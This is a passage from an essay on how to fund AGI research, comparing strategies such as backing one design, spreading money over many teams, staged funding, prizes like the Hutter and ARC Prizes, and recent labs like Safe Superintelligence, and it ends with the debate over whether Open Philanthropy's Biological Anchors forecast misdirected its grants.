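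The cost of each attempt is falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues expect the price of running a fixed AI task to drop at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A funder with a level budget could then pay for four times as many attempts each year as the year before, and ideas would have to become four times as hard to find each year to cancel the gain. But the gain applies only to research that today's models can already do.

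Most everyday AI research isn't like that yet, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose these tasks made up all of research, and the 46% the agents completed in October took no human time. People would then need 54% as long for the same work, which would raise effective effort about 1.85-fold. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, progress would be only about 27% faster. The real gain from these tasks is probably smaller, since people have to check the results and many important tasks take much longer than four hours.

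This is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because researchers used AI. With the same λ, doubling the pace would require almost six times as much effective effort. Returns may diminish much less with extra researchers in AI than with extra tests in chess, or AI may help most with the few tasks that limit overall progress. METR may also have attributed too much of the speedup to AI.

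AI systems also seem to change which ideas people look for. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes an analysis of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI methods published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. Productive people may have been the first to adopt AI, so some of the difference in output probably existed already. In the same analysis, the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%, because work with AI moved towards subjects with plenty of data. The shrinkage is small, but it's the same kind of crowding that Lu and colleagues found in computer science. If this continues, AI will make ideas easier to find mainly in subjects where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check.

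## How funders can act when they do not know whether ideas are exhausted

Anyone deciding in 2026 whether to pay for AGI research has to choose before economists know whether its returns are above or below 1. Funders can use the money in roughly six ways, and each suits a different guess about what is holding the field back.

| Choice | When it works best |
|---|---|
| Decline and wait | Computers are the obstacle, and they are getting cheaper anyway |
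| Back one design | The funder can tell a good design from a bad one |
| Spread the money over many approaches | Approaches fail for unrelated reasons |
| Fund in stages | Early results show which teams will succeed |
| Offer a prize | Someone can write a test that only real progress will pass |
| Build shared computers | Good ideas exist but lack machines |

Under Goertzel's $25 million plan, a sponsor would back one design. Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing similarly chose their main methods at the start, with far more money. Richfield wanted to spread the money instead.

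### Legg's plan to back several teams

In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg suggested combining several of these. He was responding to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Legg understood it, the institute believed AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming for a provably correct design, had any hope of producing a safe system. Legg thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", meant almost certain failure.

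He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that failed to make progress and take on teams with new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. When one team began making serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

This plan depends on somebody recognising progress while it is still small. A parent organisation that compared programs on the computers of 1975 would probably have dropped the learning programs, because handcrafted ones beat them on slow machines. The safety work would also have to catch up quickly if models keep improving at the pace METR measured in 2026. DeepMind never tested the plan because it became a single laboratory inside Google.

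### What forty teams would buy

Richfield's billion dollars would pay for 40 teams at $25 million each. If each team independently has a 1% chance of building AGI, the probability that all 40 fail is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 33%.

That figure depends heavily on the teams failing for unrelated reasons. The next table covers the case where no team can succeed unless computers are already fast enough, and nobody knows whether they are. In every row, a single team still has a 1% chance of success overall.

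| Chance that computers are fast enough | Each team's chance if they are | Chance that at least one of 40 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 33% |
| 50% | 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

A funder who studies the proposals one at a time can't tell which row applies, because the teams look equally unpromising in every row. The low-hanging-fruit dispute is largely about which row is right. Richfield treated each untried approach as a separate chance, as in the top row. If Mahoney was right that the easy ideas had gone, every team would face the same shortage of good ideas, and funding 40 teams would be little better than funding one.

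People who blame slow computers also belong near the bottom of the table, but they can wait, because the same 40 teams might have much better odds ten years later. Waiting doesn't ease a shortage of ideas unless somebody keeps looking for them.

In the row where the odds are 10% and 10%, the first ten teams give a 6.5% chance of success. The other 30 teams cost $750 million and add just over three percentage points. That money might do more good if spent on testing whether computers are fast enough, or on faster computers.

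The hardware for training GPT-4 cost about $800 million, so a billion dollars at 2023 prices would have bought only one such machine. If the 40 teams shared it equally, each would get about nine days a year, but GPT-4's training took around three months. The funder would still have to choose a few teams. Sharing works better when each user needs only a little capacity, as with DARPA's service for making experimental chips.

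A funder working in stages could give all 40 teams $5 million, then give the best eight $100 million each. If the early results are reliable enough that any eventual winner is among the eight, the chance of success is still at least 33%, and the winner has four times as much money. If the funder's choice is no better than random and the extra money doesn't help, the chance falls to 8%.

Forty teams also offer less variety if they all learned the same methods. Researchers have crowded into a few topics since 2017, so an open call for proposals in 2026 would probably bring in many variations on language models. A funder who wants unrelated approaches has to search for them.

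Even enthusiasts have doubted that money alone would remove the obstacle. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the answers of 21 people questioned at the 2009 AGI conference. Their median date for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test was 2040. When the researchers asked them to imagine $100 billion of new funding, their dates moved by only a few years. A typing error changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms, which makes the result harder to interpret, but either sum was far more than anyone was offering.

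### When success is the danger

These calculations assume that success is good. MIRI's supporters thought that an unsafe AGI would be worse than none. If so, a 33% chance of building one is a reason to withhold the money. Goertzel called this view the "Scary Idea" and rejected it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). He accepted that the ethics of AGI mattered a great deal, but expected people to learn about it mainly by building and studying simple AGI systems.

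In 2012 an AI company called Vicarious raised $15 million, some of it from Good Ventures, the foundation that later became Open Philanthropy's main funder. One worried observer imagined that this could lead to $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money paid for basic research on making AI more capable, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work by people with strong incentives to succeed and weak incentives to be careful. Someone replied that AI already had perhaps 10,000 researchers. If so, the imagined research would have added about 1.5% to the field's yearly effort.

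So a small funder hardly speeds up the field by adding people, but a small project can speed it up a great deal by showing everyone else what works. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, gives examples from people who were themselves worried about AI. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a way of training language models on human judgements of their answers. They meant it as a safety technique, and it turned text predictors into useful assistants. Some people in the same community worked out scaling laws early, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

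As henryaj admits, nobody knows whether all this would have happened anyway. It probably would have, but later, since the largest technology companies had the money in 2020 but were not convinced the approach would work. Anyone who funds and publishes a cheap demonstration that an approach works also convinces every other company. Legg's plan has the same problem, because it would develop safety ideas in the background while its teams tried to show that AGI was possible.

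### Prizes

A prize lets a funder avoid choosing between approaches, because the money goes to whoever passes the test. Marcus Hutter, who had written with Legg about universal intelligence, started the Hutter Prize in 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and enlarged the sample to the billion bytes of text that Mahoney used in his tests. Each 1% improvement on the record earns €5,000. From 2021 to 2024, four winning entries shortened the compressed file by 5%, from about 117 million bytes to about 111 million, and together earned less than €30,000.

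Hutter's prize has cost little, and it gives fairly clean evidence that ideas for predicting text had not run out. His rules limit computing power by requiring an entry to finish in about two days on one core of an ordinary processor with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. The size of the program also counts, so GPT-3 could never have entered, because its weights take up well over a hundred times as much space as the text. Hutter therefore rewarded text prediction, which was the right skill, but his rules excluded the very large models that made it so useful.

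The ARC Prize has attracted many more people. It uses tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, in which the solver must work out the rule of a coloured-square puzzle from a few examples. Contestants' programs run without internet access on puzzles they have never seen, and the grand prize required a score of 85%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, reported that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the best score on the second version of the test was 24%.

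In December 2026 four teams passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. This contest and a newer one together drew 8,466 teams and awarded nearly $1 million, or less than $120 per team. By this measure, prizes are a cheap way to buy effort.

Much of that effort rests on work that other people paid for. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that Chen's system used open-source AI. Faisal reports that a small model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above the 2025 winner's score but far below Chen's, although the two sets of puzzles differ.

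The contest also drew out some unfashionable approaches. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without a neural network that searches for the short set of rules that best explains the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, while the 2025 winner's program cost $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger combined the two programs and scored 31.53%. This is close to what Richfield had in mind, a neglected approach that somebody tested very cheaply. It helped as an addition but was far too weak by itself. Case and Danger don't think the field should go back to programs without neural networks.

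The newer contest uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. When it came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1%, on games that people could finish with no preparation. The scoring penalizes extra moves heavily. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. A model that finished every level with 11% more moves than the person would score about 81%.

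ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had reached 62.7% by September, in a test that cost $26,000. By December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%. The best contest entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Contest entries use much less computing than the companies do and face a different set of games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the companies made their gains at about the same time as the contestants, and $700,000 is too little to have influenced the companies.

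A prize needs a good test, as DARPA found with its 1,000-word vocabulary. The Decoder describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with software that people had written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize keeps its contest games hidden to guard against software written for particular games. It also replaces a test once programs can pass it, and plans a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027. In 2026 it added prizes halfway through the contest, starting with $37,500, for the best entries with published code, to encourage people to try new ideas (ARC Prize, 2026). This is a form of staged funding that also lets contestants learn from one another.

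Prizes can't do much about a shortage of computing power, though, because contestants have to find their own machines. Rules that keep a contest affordable also exclude any idea that only works on a large machine.

### Laboratories founded since 2024 on other routes

Private investors have recently put much larger sums into researchers who think today's language models are not enough. They have bet the most on Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the original strategy of making models steadily bigger, and reports that he has moved away from it. He thinks nobody yet knows what makes intelligence possible, and his company may not build on today's language models.

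| Laboratory | Route | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Secret; Sutskever wants to understand how learning generalises | $7–8 billion |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence (Yann LeCun) | Models that learn from video and sensors to predict what will happen in the world | about $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver, who led AlphaGo) | Learning from the program's own experience instead of human text | about $1.1 billion |

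Xataka lists rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion for Safe Superintelligence and $5 billion from the chip company Nvidia in July 2026, which add up to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. The company has a little over 50 staff, so either total is more than $100 million a person. Goertzel's budget came to less than $1 million a person over five years.

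According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI had no product when Nvidia invested and planned to use the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. So a laboratory that exists to find a new idea is spending heavily on computing power to look for it. Sutskever seems to think that a lack of computing power holds back even people who reject the usual approach.

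Xataka argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much in Safe Superintelligence without reasonable certainty that the work was making progress. The investment is weak evidence of that, because Nvidia can afford to be wrong and should recover some of the money by selling the company chips. Globes reported in late August 2026 that Safe Superintelligence's first model might be days away.

It is too early to judge any of these laboratories, since OpenAI took almost five years to get from its founding to GPT-3. A much better way of learning should eventually show up in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar situations, but the leading commercial scores that Faisal gives belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

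Together, the investors are running something like Legg's portfolio, but one stake now costs as much as all of Richfield's 40 teams, and no parent organisation is developing safety ideas for whichever laboratory pulls ahead.

### Did Open Philanthropy's forecast misdirect its grants?

Funders can lose by expecting too much progress or too little, and in 2025 and 2026 people argued over whether Open Philanthropy, the philanthropic funder most interested in AI, had expected too little. In 2020 it published a report known as Biological Anchors by Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff. She estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. She based the estimate on comparisons with quantities from biology, such as the calculations a brain does in a lifetime, and then worked out when somebody could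 afford that much computing. Her median date was about 2050.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) claims that this forecast was badly wrong and controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, recalled Open Philanthropy staff saying that such views would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He also objected to a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. In his view, staff could discuss other opinions, but those opinions didn't affect grants. He added that Open Philanthropy's essay contest to change its mind about AI gave all its prize money to people who argued that AGI was further off or less dangerous.

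According to one reply, grant decisions had depended heavily on whether a project looked good if AGI came within 30 years or if the risk of ruin was above 10%, and many staff believed that both were true. The organisation had also promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it ignored the possibility of early AGI. That grant was nearly a quarter of all the donations OpenAI ever received, so anyone who thinks OpenAI made the world more dangerous could consider it a worse mistake than scepticism about early AGI.

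Other forecasts were much less accurate. In 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records in prediction contests expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, rising to $100 million by 2030. GPT-4's final run had already cost about $40 million by March 2023. In a 2020 report, Cotra predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. In 2017 he bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, but in December 2022 he guessed that AGI would take "surprisingly long" from then.

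The essayist Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), calls Cotra's report "incredibly prescient" about the growth of AI through ever larger training runs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the report's predicted date was wrong and that the report probably made policy worse. One of the report's comparisons counted the computing done by every animal during evolution, over 90% of which came from nematode worms. The essay takes this as a sign that the whole method had lost touch with reality. Alexander answers that the extreme comparisons cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date.

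Much of the error concerned the question that divided Richfield and Mahoney. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years, which gives about a fourfold saving in five years. The measured saving for language models up to 2023 was 2.7-fold a year, or about 140-fold in five years. Even the bottom of the plausible range gives 19-fold. She had greatly underestimated how many useful ideas were left.

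Her date can't yet be called wrong, because economic growth hasn't sped up tenfold. Nobody in the dispute listed good proposals that Open Philanthropy had turned down because it thought AGI was distant. Yudkowsky was right that the published forecast was too slow, but the claim that it misdirected the grants remains unproven.

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) shows the risk of disbelief. In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers where they will do the most good. He wrote that its worries about AI were a distraction from helping the world's poorest people. He assumed that universities, banks and insurers would have reacted if the danger were real. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who went on to found much of the research into what happens inside neural networks. Matthews now works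 for Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, and calls his old view extremely wrong.

His old worry still describes the harm that believing hype can do. A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* defends committing a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to AI, because so few others do the work. A common estimate is that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, so $300 million would save about 60,000 lives if that cost held. By Matthews's figures, companies are on course to spend $650–700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and $300 million is less than 0.1% of that. If AI disappoints, investors will lose far more money than the charities, but some people will have gone without medicine they needed.

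A funder can plan for several scenarios without settling on one date. In the discussion of the Biological Anchors report, an analyst recalled having to forecast in 2015 how much carbon fibre carmakers would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he refused to print a number and instead gave his bosses a chart of the ways the market might develop and what to do in each case.
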